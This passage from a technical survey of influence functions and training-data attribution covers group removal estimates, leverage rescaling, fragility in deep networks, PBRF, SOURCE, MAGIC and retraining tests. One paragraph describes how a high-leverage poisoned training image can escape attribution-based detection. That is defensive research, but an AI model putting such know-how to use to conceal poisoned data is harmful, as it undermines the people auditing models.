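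Suppose a dataset contains ten copies of an unusual example, which together supply 90% of the curvature in one direction. Removing one copy leaves 91% of the curvature to resist the model's movement, but removing all ten leaves only 10%. If the original estimate for one copy is 1 unit and the loss is quadratic, removing one copy actually moves the model by $1/(1-0.09)\approx1.10$ units, and removing all ten moves it by $10/(1-0.9)=100$. The original estimator gives 10 for the group. Adding up ten exact single-copy effects gives only 11, so better single-example estimates would not solve the problem.

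Examples also interact when the measured quantity is nonlinear in the parameters. If the test loss is $\tfrac12\theta^2$ and $\theta$ starts at 0, two removals that each increase $\theta$ by 1 raise the loss by 0.5 separately but by 2 together.

### How sums compare with retraining

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tried to make the sums as inaccurate as possible. They fitted logistic regression to five datasets of 1,800 to 55,000 examples: hospital readmissions, spam emails, photographs of dogs and fish, MNIST digits, and sentences about whether a chemical causes a disease. They then built groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data in seven ways:

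- examples with similar values of one feature
- clusters of examples with similar features
- clusters of examples with similar gradients
- random examples from one class
- random examples from the whole dataset
- examples with large positive influence on a test loss
- examples with large negative influence on a test loss

This gave about 1,700 groups per dataset, and they refitted the model without each one. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, whether they measured a test prediction, a test loss or the loss on the removed examples. The predicted effects were often far from the actual ones in size, and usually too small.

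However, the estimates were not consistently too small for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. A convex loss lies above its linear approximation, so for a given parameter change the approximation overestimates any fall in the loss. This error offsets the underestimate of the parameter change.

The correlation also held for groups not constructed for the test. It was about 1 across 28 groups that each contained the examples labelled by one automatic rule, and 0.77 to 0.86 across 380 groups that each contained the examples written by one crowdworker.

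Koh and colleagues could not explain why the correlation was so high, and they showed that it does not always hold. From 120 artificial points with 60 features, they chose the 120 pairs for which the original estimator and the Newton step differed most in direction. They found a test point for which the two estimates were almost uncorrelated and sometimes had opposite signs. On the real datasets, the Newton step was much closer to the refitted models than the original estimator was, with the largest errors on the hospital data.

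### The Newton step and a second-order approximation

Write $H_S$ for the removed examples' part of the Hessian. The Newton step, which uses only the remaining data's curvature, is then

$$\Delta=(H-H_S)^{-1}g.$$

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, derived a correction that reuses $H^{-1}$ instead of computing a new inverse for each group. They change the weight of every example in the group by a fraction $\epsilon$ and adjust the other weights so that the total stays the same. They then expand the new minimum in powers of $\epsilon$, keep the terms in $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon^2$, and drop the third derivatives of the loss. Removal corresponds to $\epsilon=-1$. If the group is a share $s$ of the training examples, the result is

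$$\Delta\approx\frac{1-2s}{(1-s)^2}\,H^{-1}g+\frac{1}{(1-s)^2}\,H^{-1}H_SH^{-1}g.$$

The second term contains the cross-terms. Both $H_S$ and $g$ are sums over the group, so their product pairs the curvature of each removed example with the gradient of every other one.

We can also get this formula directly from the Newton step. If the group had exactly its proportional share of the curvature, $H_S$ would equal $sH$ and the remaining Hessian would be $(1-s)H$. Writing

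$$H-H_S=(1-s)H-(H_S-sH)$$

and expanding the inverse to first order in the last bracket gives the same two terms. The second-order estimate is therefore accurate when the group's curvature is close to its proportional share, however large the group is, and poor when a few examples supply most of the curvature.

The published theorem adds a term in $\epsilon$ and a term in $\epsilon^2$ to estimate the effect of increasing the group's weight. For a removal, only the $\epsilon$ term changes sign, so an implementation that negates the whole sum gives the $\epsilon^2$ correction the wrong sign.

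Basu and colleagues tested the formula with logistic regression on MNIST and on 10,000 artificial points, removing between 1.6% and 60% of the data. For random MNIST groups larger than 36% of the data, it almost always improved the correlation with retraining by more than 40%. For groups drawn from a single class, it improved the correlation by at least 15% at every size. The formula made little difference for small random groups, whose removal barely changes the model.

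A second-order estimate is not a sum over examples, so the examples with the highest scores don't necessarily form the most influential group. Basu and colleagues used an optimization method to find groups with higher influence than the top-scoring examples, but they measured that influence with the same second-order formula and did not retrain the model to check it.

### Leverage and rescaled influence functions

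The leverage of a training example measures how much of the curvature along its own direction that example supplies. In a linear model with input vector $x_i$, the example's gradient is a multiple of $x_i$ and its Hessian is $w_ix_ix_i^{\top}$. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for squared error and $p_i(1-p_i)$ for a logistic regression that predicts probability $p_i$. The leverage is

$$h_i=\frac{w_i}{n}\,x_i^{\top}H^{-1}x_i.$$

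An example's leverage lies between 0 and 1. In linear regression, it is how much the prediction for that example changes when its label rises by one unit. A leverage near 1 means that the model fits the example almost regardless of the rest of the data. Without regularization, the leverages add up to the number of parameters $d$, so their average is $d/n$.

By the Sherman-Morrison formula, removing one example's curvature gives

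$$\Big(H-\frac{w_i}{n}x_ix_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}x_i=\frac{H^{-1}x_i}{1-h_i}.$$

The Newton step for a single example is therefore its original estimate divided by $1-h_i$. The rescaled influence function of Rubinstein and Hopkins adds these corrected estimates over the group:

$$\Delta\approx\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\frac{H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta)}{1-h_i}.$$

The corrected estimate is still a sum of one term per example, and in a linear model it needs no further matrix inversions. But each term accounts only for the curvature lost by removing its own example, not the curvature lost by removing the rest of the group.

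In *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins add a doubly rescaled version, which multiplies the whole sum by $n/(n-k)$ when $k$ of the $n$ training examples are removed. This factor accounts for the overall loss of curvature when a large random sample is removed.

### Two removals worked through

In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, removing both 3 and 6 lowers the mean from 3 to 1.5, a change of −1.5. The gradients at the removed points are 0 and −3, so $g=-0.75$. Since $H=1$, the original estimate of the change is also −0.75. Each point supplies a quarter of the curvature and has leverage 0.25, so rescaling gives $-0.75/0.75=-1$. The Newton step divides $g$ by the remaining curvature of 0.5 and gives the exact change, −1.5. The second-order formula gives the same result, since $s=0.5$ makes its first term zero and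 its second term $4\times0.5\times(-0.75)=-1.5$.

The second-order estimate is exact here because all four points have the same curvature. The points differ in curvature if we instead fit a line through the origin to three copies of the point $(1,1)$ and one point $(3,9)$. Removing the last point lowers the slope from 2.5 to 1. That point is a quarter of the data but supplies three quarters of the curvature.

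| Estimate | Mean, removing 3 and 6 | Slope, removing (3, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.75 | −0.375 |
| Rescaled | −1.00 | −1.50 |
| Doubly rescaled | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Second-order | −1.50 | −0.83 |
| Newton step | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| True change | −1.50 | −1.50 |

Rescaling works best when one example dominates a direction, and the second-order correction works best when many ordinary examples are removed together. The doubly rescaled estimate is too large in both cases because its two factors partly correct for the same lost curvature. The overlap is large only because there are four data points. For a mean of a million numbers, the estimate would be too large by about one part in a million.

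### How the errors grow

Rubinstein and Hopkins worked out how fast these errors grow for logistic regression with Gaussian features, when both $k$ and $d$ are far smaller than $\sqrt n$. For a random group, the Newton step's error is of order $kd/n^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The gap between the Newton step and the original estimate is larger by a factor of about

$$\sqrt{k/d}+\sqrt{d/k}.$$

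For a model with 100 parameters and one removed example, this factor is about 10. The Newton step has no clear advantage when the number of removed examples is close to the number of parameters.

They prove that, for the worst-case choice of removed examples, the rescaled estimate differs from the Newton step by no more than the order of the Newton step's own worst-case error. For large random groups, the rescaled estimate is less accurate than the Newton step, and the doubly rescaled version closes that gap. They confirm this by removing random examples from a synthetic dataset of 65,536 points with 512 features and from a set of film reviews.

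The worst-case result relies on Gaussian features, which make near-duplicates extremely unlikely. For the ten copies in the earlier example, rescaling gives $10/0.91\approx11$, while the Newton step gives 100. The rescaled estimate could therefore fail on a dataset with many repeated documents or images.

### When parameters are as numerous as examples

The original estimator does badly in models with many parameters because the average leverage is $d/n$. Rubinstein and Hopkins used five two-class problems in the comparison with refitted logistic regressions described earlier, with features from pretrained networks or word counts. One problem had 1,800 images and 2,048 features. For each way of choosing a group, they removed 40 sets ranging from 0.1% to 5% of the training data. The rescaled estimates agreed closely with the refitted models on nearly every problem.

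They also varied the number of film reviews in a dataset with 512 features. The two estimators nearly agreed when there were far more reviews than features, and the original one became less accurate as the number of reviews fell. Strong regularization made the original estimator more accurate on the dog and fish images, since it adds curvature that remains when examples are removed. The rescaled estimates also had visible errors on sound recordings and on some of the smaller sets of reviews.

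These results help answer the question that Koh and colleagues left open. If all examples have similar leverage, the original estimates are too small by the same factor, so the ranking of groups is still correct. On photographs of cats and dogs, however, the relation between the original estimates and the actual effects depended on how the groups were chosen. A group with a larger estimate could have a smaller actual effect, so the ranking was also wrong.

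Leverage can also help an attacker hide a poisoned training example. Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled test photograph of a car or truck to the training data to change the model's prediction for that photograph. Someone looking for the cause would estimate how removing each training example changes the prediction. The original estimator understated the poisoned image's effect, whereas the rescaled one was close to the truth. With a leverage of 0.9, for example, the original estimate is a tenth of the real effect, so the image could look harmless. The experiment did not measure how often a detector would catch the image. They do not expect rescaling to be a secure defence against poisoning in general.

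Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Newfluence*, independently arrived at the same factor for single examples. They prove that when $d$ and $n$ grow in proportion, the original estimate of a change in test loss approaches $1-h_i$ times the true change, so its error can be as large as the effect itself. Their estimator applies the corrected parameter change and then evaluates the test loss $f$ directly, without a linear approximation:

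$$f\Big(\hat\theta+\frac{H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i,\hat\theta)}{n(1-h_i)}\Big)-f(\hat\theta).$$

Zou and colleagues tested Newfluence on artificial data with 250 to 1,000 examples and twice as many parameters, using regularized logistic regression. With weak regularization, the average leverage was about 0.69, so the original estimate for a typical example was less than a third of the true effect. The original estimates still had a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.88 with the true effects, so about 94% of pairs were in the right order. Newfluence's correlation was 0.99 to 1.00. With strong regularization, the average leverage fell to about 0.05 and both methods ranked the examples perfectly. They removed only one example at a time, so their results do not cover the removal of groups.

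### Beyond convex models

There is less evidence for neural networks, and it is less consistent. Basu and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers on MNIST, with damping of 0.01. Both the original and the second-order estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the retraining results, although the second-order estimate did marginally better. In the ship-removal experiment described earlier, the second-order edit retained less accuracy than the original edit.

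*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) leaves the parameter estimate alone and corrects the measured quantity. With $\Delta=H^{-1}g$ and $H_f$ for the Hessian of $f$, it estimates the change as

$$\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H_f\Delta.$$

The second term is a sum over pairs of removed examples. In a classifier, a pair of similar examples typically contributes a positive amount if the two have the same label, since they are partly redundant, and a negative amount if they have different labels, since together they mark the boundary between classes.

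The paper uses groups of very similar examples to compare estimates with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, including fully connected networks and ResNet-9. The new estimator had the highest rank correlation in all six, up to 0.67 higher than the plain sum. Adding the correction by Basu and colleagues either made little difference or lowered the correlation substantially. The paper argues that in a non-convex model the retrained parameters need not change smoothly as examples lose weight, which makes a second-order expansion in that weight unreliable.

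However, any error in the estimated parameter change also affects the pairwise term. Suppose we remove 3 and 6 from the four numbers and measure the change in loss on a test point at 5. The loss rises by 4.125, but the plain estimate is 1.5, and the pairwise term raises it only to 1.78. With the Newton step's parameter change, the same formula gives exactly 4.125. The large gains in the experiments may come from the choice of target, which was the average loss on held-out data. A trained model is usually near the minimum of that loss, where the linear term is small and the curvature matters more.

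The same idea worked for adding data to a language model. The method picked 13,534 of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on each of seven tasks, lowering a candidate's score if it resembled examples already chosen. The resulting models averaged 66.85, compared with 63.00 for random selection and 57.31 for plain influence scores. This is good evidence that redundancy matters, but the experiment did not compare the predicted effects with those measured by retraining.

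Rescaled influence functions have not had a comparable test, since Rubinstein and Hopkins used only logistic regression. They write that the leverage shortcut also works for networks with ReLU units, because each example adds a low-rank term to the Hessian. In a network with several layers, that is exactly true of the Gauss-Newton matrix but not of the full Hessian.

Their theory covers some non-convex models. If the loss on the remaining data curves upwards strongly enough around the end of the Newton step, and its curvature changes little along the step, a local minimum of that loss lies nearby. Earlier guarantees required this curvature throughout the region where training might search. But a network retrained from a new random start may settle in a different minimum, and flat directions can violate the curvature condition even close to the Newton step.

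## Estimates for models that are not at a unique minimum

The original estimator tracks how one minimum of the loss moves as the weight on the removed examples decreases. Retraining a neural network instead starts from random parameters, and the result depends on those parameters, the order of the data and when training stops.

After removing a training example, we can retrain from the initial parameters, which researchers call a cold start, or continue from the trained ones, which they call a warm start. The two can end in different places when the loss on the remaining data has more than one minimum. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and two training examples, with losses $\tfrac12(\theta_1-1)^2$ and $\tfrac12(\theta_2-1)^2$. Training from $(0,0)$ ends at $(1,1)$. If we remove the second example, a cold start ends at $(1,0)$, because the remaining loss doesn't depend on $\theta_2$.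 A warm start stays at $(1,1)$, because the remaining loss is already zero there. Both points are minima of the remaining loss, as is every point with $\theta_1=1$. The original estimator also gives a change of zero, because the removed example has zero gradient at $(1,1)$.

Early stopping adds a second discrepancy. Suppose training on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 stopped at 3.5, before reaching the mean of 3. Training to convergence without the 6 ends at 2, a change of −1.5. Finishing the training accounts for −0.5 of that change, which would happen even if no number were removed.

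Two models trained on the same data can also differ because of random initialization and data order. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) splits the expected squared error of any prediction about a retrained model into two parts. The first is the squared distance between the prediction and the average outcome over many retrainings. The second is the variance of the outcomes around that average, which no attribution method can reduce.

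### The dispute over fragility

Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 came from a network with about 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, asked whether the agreement extends to other networks. They began with Iris, a set of measurements of 150 flowers, using networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

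For larger networks, they picked the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the largest scores for it. They removed each of the 40 in turn and continued training from the existing parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
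| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, correlations fall as networks get deeper. But weight decay does not always improve the estimates, and it made them worse for VGG13 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each correlation is also based on one test image and 40 removals, and a rank correlation over 40 unrelated pairs has a standard error of about 0.16. The choice of test image can affect the correlation as much as the choice of network. For the small convolutional network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images.

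On ImageNet, with 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues doubted both the influence estimates and the retraining results used to check them. When they trained the original ResNet-50 for two more epochs on all the data, the loss on one of their two test images changed by 0.679, which could easily hide the effect of removing a single image.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of statistical testing. However, they retrained only the last layer, so their test is weak evidence about influence that passes through changes in earlier layers. Their results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 support the pessimistic finding, since only a small fully connected network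 on MNIST had a significant correlation and the correlation fell sharply with model size.

Their criticism of the protocol is stronger. During warm-start retraining on MNIST, the test loss jumped sharply, which suggests that the network left its starting minimum, while the formula describes movement within that minimum. They also show that rank correlation can mislead. It was 0.85 both for an Iris network whose estimates matched the true changes up to scale and for an MNIST network whose estimates deviated widely from them. Failure in these tests therefore shows that the estimator does not predict this kind of retraining, but not which assumption caused the failure.

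### Splitting the error and changing the target

To identify the cause, Juhan Bae and four co-authors divided the disagreement into five parts in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They started from cold-start retraining and changed the procedure one step at a time until it matched the computed estimate:

1. Start from the trained parameters instead of the initial ones (the warm-start gap).
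2. Add a penalty for moving away from those parameters, which is what damping does (the proximity gap).
3. Replace the training loss with one for which the trained parameters are already optimal (the non-convergence gap).
4. Replace the network's outputs and the loss with their local approximations (the linearization error).
5. Use an iterative solver instead of an exact inverse (the solver error).

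The third step produces the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $u_i(\theta)$ be the model's output on example $i$, and let $\varphi_i$ be the loss on that example as a function of the output. The PBRF is the set of parameters that minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(u_i(\theta),u_i(\hat\theta)\big)-\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\ell(z_i,\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2,$$

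where $D_i$ is the Bregman divergence

$$D_i(u,\hat u)=\varphi_i(u)-\varphi_i(\hat u)-\nabla\varphi_i(\hat u)^{\top}(u-\hat u).$$

The divergence is the loss minus its tangent at the old output, so it is zero at that output and grows as the prediction changes. For squared error, it is half the squared change in the prediction. For cross-entropy, minimizing it is equivalent to training with the model's old predictions as labels. The first term therefore keeps predictions close to their old values, the second raises the loss on the removed examples, and the third keeps the parameters close to $\hat\theta$.

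Expanding the objective around $\hat\theta$ connects it to the estimator. The divergence contributes no gradient there, and its curvature is exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, so the quadratic approximation is

$$-g^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}(G+\lambda I)\Delta.$$

Its minimum is $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g$, the damped estimate. In the example of the mean that stopped at 3.5, removing the 6 changes the undamped PBRF by −0.83, while retraining to convergence gives a change of −1.5. The PBRF leaves out the movement that further training would have caused even with the 6 included. The influence estimate is −0.625, which differs from the PBRF because, as usual, it ignores the curvature lost when the 6 is removed.

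The experiments removed 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured each part of the error by how much it changed the outputs on the training set. All five parts were small for logistic regression. The first three parts were the largest in fully connected and convolutional networks, an autoencoder and a small transformer, where linearization and solver errors were usually at least ten times smaller. For the transformer, which was trained for only ten epochs, non-convergence was the largest part. The table gives rank correlations between estimated changes in test loss and three possible targets, for networks trained on MNIST.

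| Network | Cold start | Warm start | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Using the PBRF as the target changes what the estimator is meant to predict more than it fixes the estimator. The PBRF shares most of the assumptions that separate the estimate from retraining, so a high correlation with it tests only the last two steps. It is still a useful target, because a developer who improves a solver can see closer agreement with the PBRF, whereas noise in single-example retraining might hide the improvement. The 2022 paper also found that the PBRF can identify influential and mislabelled examples. The PBRF is less useful to an editor, who wants a retrained model, because the first three gaps are then real errors.

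The agreement also weakened as the share of removed examples grew, with linearization error rising sharply and the warm-start gap widening. Stronger damping reduced linearization and solver error but increased the proximity gap, so it brought the estimate closer to the PBRF while moving the PBRF further from the result of retraining.

### Further training when only the final model is available

Someone who downloads an open-weight model may have its training data but no way to repeat its training. Wei and colleagues argue that attribution in this case should measure how sensitive the final model is to an example, since nobody can go back and measure what the example contributed. As their standard, they continue training the final model twice, once on all the data and once without the example, and take the difference in the measured quantity between the two runs. Subtracting the result of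 the run on all the data removes the effect of the extra training itself. They average the difference over many random data orders.

They derive an influence function for this standard without assuming a convex loss or a zero gradient. Let $\delta=-(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L(\hat\theta)$ be the predicted movement from further training on all the data. The estimated effect of leaving out $z$ is

$$\frac1n(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\big[\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)+\nabla^2\ell(z,\hat\theta)\,\delta\big].$$

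The bracket approximates the example's gradient at the point where further training would end. For the mean that stopped at 3.5, $\delta=-0.5$ and the bracket is $-2.5-0.5=-3$, so the estimate is −0.75, the same as the original estimator's at the true minimum. Wei and colleagues call such formulas generalized influence functions, a name Lyu and colleagues use for something else. When training has converged, $\delta$ is zero and only the damped original estimator remains. Wei and colleagues drop the $\delta$ term in their main experiments to match existing methods, so those experiments do not test the new formula.

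The experiments used four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 photographs and film-review sentences to compare eight gradient-based methods against further training. For each dataset, the researchers left out 50 or 100 training examples, one at a time, and averaged the results over 100 random orders. They scored each method by cosine similarity, which ignores an overall error in scale.

The plain inner product of gradients was among the most accurate methods at first, but its similarity fell with further training. DataInf behaved almost identically. Conjugate gradient and LiSSA with the Gauss-Newton matrix held steady or improved, but never reached the inner product's early peak. LiSSA was consistently worse with the true Hessian than with the Gauss-Newton matrix, and TRAK restricted to a single model did poorly. All methods had much lower similarities on the photographs and sentences than on the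 tables.

A quadratic loss explains the decline. After $k$ steps of size $\eta$, the effect of a removal along a direction of curvature $\mu$ is the example's gradient component, divided by $n$, times

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta\mu)^k}{\mu}.$$

For small $k$ this is about $k\eta$ regardless of curvature, so gradients alone predict the scores. As $k$ grows it approaches $1/\mu$, and predicting the scores requires curvature. The ranking of methods therefore depends on how much further training the tester chooses, and Wei and colleagues do not say how much is right. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first 10 or 20 random orders, which suggests that the test could use fewer orders and less compute.

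### Following the training path

With access to the training run itself, we can track the effect of a removal from step to step. Let $d_t$ be the change that the removal has caused in the parameters by step $t$. For stochastic gradient descent with batches of size $B$, to first order,

$$d_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,d_t+\frac{\eta_t}{B}\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t),$$

where $H_t$ is the batch's Hessian and the last term appears only when the batch contains $z$. This calculation, called unrolling, needs no minimum of any kind. Differentiating backwards through the run in the ordinary way, however, requires every intermediate state in memory.

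SOURCE replaces the individual steps with averages. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, divide training into $M$ segments and assume that the average Hessian $\bar H_s$ and the example's average gradient $\bar g_s$ are constant within segment $s$. If $\tau_s$ is the average learning rate times the number of steps, the estimated change is

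$$\frac1n\sum_{s=1}^{M}\Big(\prod_{r>s}e^{-\tau_r\bar H_r}\Big)\big(I-e^{-\tau_s\bar H_s}\big)\bar H_s^{-1}\bar g_s.$$

The terms to the right of the product give the effect that builds up during segment $s$. The product determines how much of that effect remains after later training, which removes almost all of it in steep directions but almost none in flat ones. SOURCE can therefore estimate the effect of data from an early training stage, which the original estimator cannot separate from the effect of later data.

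Stopping training early therefore acts like damping, as does stopping LiSSA early. Within one segment, the SOURCE factor $(1-e^{-\tau\mu})/\mu$ behaves much like the damped inverse $1/(\mu+\lambda)$ with $\lambda=1/\tau$. A learning rate of 0.1 for 100 steps gives $\tau=10$ and $\lambda=0.1$. At curvature $\mu=0.01$, the SOURCE factor is 9.5 and the damped inverse is 9.1, while the undamped inverse is 100.

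In the experiments, SOURCE used six saved checkpoints in three segments with EK-FAC curvature, which takes about six times as much computation as one EK-FAC estimate. On models of up to 120 million parameters, it generally had a higher LDS than TRAK, TracIn and EK-FAC, with one exception being CIFAR-10 when scores were averaged over ten models. Its advantage was clearest where the original assumptions fail. On networks trained for three epochs with partly corrupted labels, EK-FAC did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. SOURCE also did well on networks trained on two datasets in sequence. In both settings, one run of SOURCE usually beat the other methods' ten-model averages. However, every method's correlation dropped sharply when only one example was removed.

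### Exact differentiation through one run

Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC drops SOURCE's averaging and removes randomness by fixing the initial parameters and data order, so the final model is a deterministic function of the weights on the training examples. They ask how this specific model would have differed with other training data. The derivative of a measured quantity with respect to all these example weights is the exact influence function of the run.

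An algorithm called REPLAY computes it. REPLAY starts from the gradient of the measured quantity at the final parameters and works backwards through training. At each step it reloads the state and batch, records how much each example's weight affected the result through that step, and carries the gradient back to the previous state. REPLAY recomputes most states from a few saved ones, which keeps memory proportional to $\log T$ for $T$ training steps.

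In tests that removed random 1% subsets of the data, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, while existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, MAGIC reached 0.97 and existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC's predicted losses were also correct in absolute size. Part of the gap between methods arises because the test repeats the same training run that MAGIC predicts, while the other methods aim to predict the average over training runs.

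MAGIC takes three to five times as long to answer one query as it takes to train the model. On CIFAR-10 that is 15 minutes on one A100 GPU, and TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long for a single query. But MAGIC needs a new backward pass for every query, so 50 queries take as long as 150 to 250 training runs, while the other methods' running times barely increase.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can measure any weighted sum of queries. The method chooses a few informative sums, adds a forward pass for each, and estimates every query's scores by projection onto the results. The paper proposes two rules for choosing the sums. The first aims to recover the scores themselves, so queries with large scores dominate, while the second gives every query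 equal weight, as an average LDS does. Each rule beat the alternatives on its own objective, for ResNet-9 and a 92-million-parameter language model.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. Starting from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps usually fixes this, but the estimates then ignore the influence of data seen in those steps.

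Even an exact derivative gives only a linear prediction, which becomes less accurate as the share of data removed grows towards 20%. In the two-parameter model, if gradient descent with a small learning rate stops when $\theta_2$ reaches 0.63, the exact derivative predicts that removing the second example lowers $\theta_2$ by 0.37, but the true drop is 0.63. If training continues until $\theta_2=0.95$, the prediction shrinks to 0.15 while the true drop grows to 0.95. By then, slightly reducing the example's weight barely changes $\theta_2$, but removing the example entirely still changes it a lot. This is an extreme case of the leverage problem, because the example supplies all the curvature for its parameter.

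### Where trajectory estimates go wrong

Another source of error in approximate unrolling is a formula that assumes the wrong optimizer. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out that common formulas assume plain gradient descent, while most modern models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradients and rescales each parameter's step. They derived a formula for AdamW and compared the estimates from both formulas against the results of retraining with one example left out of a single step. The table gives rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

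| Model | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Matching the optimizer helps everywhere, but the learning rate matters about as much. Most of the remaining error comes from linearizing the parameter update. A larger learning rate increases the error at each step, and more of these errors accumulate when more training steps follow the removal. At a learning rate of 0.001, the corrected formula is still nearly useless for the convolutional network. Deng and colleagues also derived a measure of each example's error that needs no retraining and has a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual error.

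These results are compatible with MAGIC's because the tests differed. Deng and colleagues tested removing one example at one step, using an approximate Hessian. Ilyas and Engstrom removed hundreds of examples from the whole run, differentiated through the actual optimizer and chose smooth training procedures. The comparison suggests that MAGIC's accuracy depends on those conditions and would not hold for an arbitrary training run. Deng and colleagues also found that, for selecting training data, estimates covering only the next few steps often worked as well as estimates over the whole run, or better.

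### Predicting a distribution of models

An estimate made with a fixed random seed applies to one model. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) instead treat training as drawing a model from a probability distribution. They define an example's influence as a difference between the distributions of a measured quantity when the model is trained with and without that example. This difference can be the change in mean, the change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

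These choices can rank different examples as most influential. In a small regression problem, removing one training point shifted the average prediction most. Removing its neighbour shifted the average only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs, and the Wasserstein distance ranked that point first. On MNIST, the method found images whose removal lowered the variance of a measurement, and retraining without them confirmed the drop.

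The distributional view also explains some of the poor results with single removals, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe as noisy rather than broken. Suppose a test loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one example shifts its mean by 0.001. With 20,000 runs that include the example and 20,000 that don't, the shift would only equal one standard error of the difference in means. We would therefore expect even a perfect estimator of the mean to correlate poorly with the results of a few retrainings.

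They also prove when influence functions arise as a limit of unrolling. Suppose that stochastic gradient descent uses a learning rate that decays at a suitable rate and that the run converges to a local minimum, which need not be unique. Suppose also that the example's gradient has no component along the flat directions of the Hessian $H$ at such minima, that the nonzero eigenvalues stay away from zero, and that training approaches the minima fast enough. Then the sensitivity of the parameters to the example's weight converges to

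$$H^{+}\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)+r_0,$$

where $\theta^*$ is the minimum the run reached, $H^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, and $r_0$ lies in the flat directions and depends on the path. If the run ends at a saddle point instead, they expect the sensitivity to grow without limit.

We can therefore approximate the distribution after a removal by training several models on all the data and shifting each by its own influence estimate. This approximation ignores $r_0$, but the omission made little difference in a test on predicting concrete strength, because the gradient of the measured quantity had almost no component in the flat directions. The correlation between unrolling and influence functions reached about 0.9 late in training and was higher for smaller learning rates. A second theorem gives a similar result for models drawn from a Boltzmann distribution, which concentrates on the global minima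 as its temperature falls. It assumes that the removed example's loss is the same at every global minimum.

The limit theorem requires weaker conditions than a unique minimum, but it covers only the derivative with respect to an example's weight at full weight, not the effect of removing the example completely. In the two-parameter model, the unrolling estimate and the influence function for the second example both converge to zero, as the theorem implies. Retraining from $(0,0)$ without that example still lowers $\theta_2$ by 1.

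## Removal and retraining tests of influence rankings

The most direct way to test a ranking is to remove training examples, retrain the model and compare the outcome with the scores. A ranking can pass one version of this test and fail another, depending on which examples the tester removes.

### Single examples and retraining noise

A leave-one-out test removes one example, retrains the model and records the change in the measured quantity $f$. The tester repeats this for many examples, then correlates the changes with the attribution scores. Koh and Liang used this test in their first checks, as did the studies in the dispute over fragility. The test matches the definition of an attribution score exactly, but it requires so much retraining that most studies check only a few dozen examples. These are often the highest-ranked ones, so the test provides little evidence about the order of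 the rest.

Randomness in training is a bigger problem. Take the noise from the earlier example, a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.1$ between training runs, and let the effects of single examples have a standard deviation of $\sigma_a=0.001$. If the tester averages $r$ runs for each removal, even perfect scores will have an expected correlation of only about

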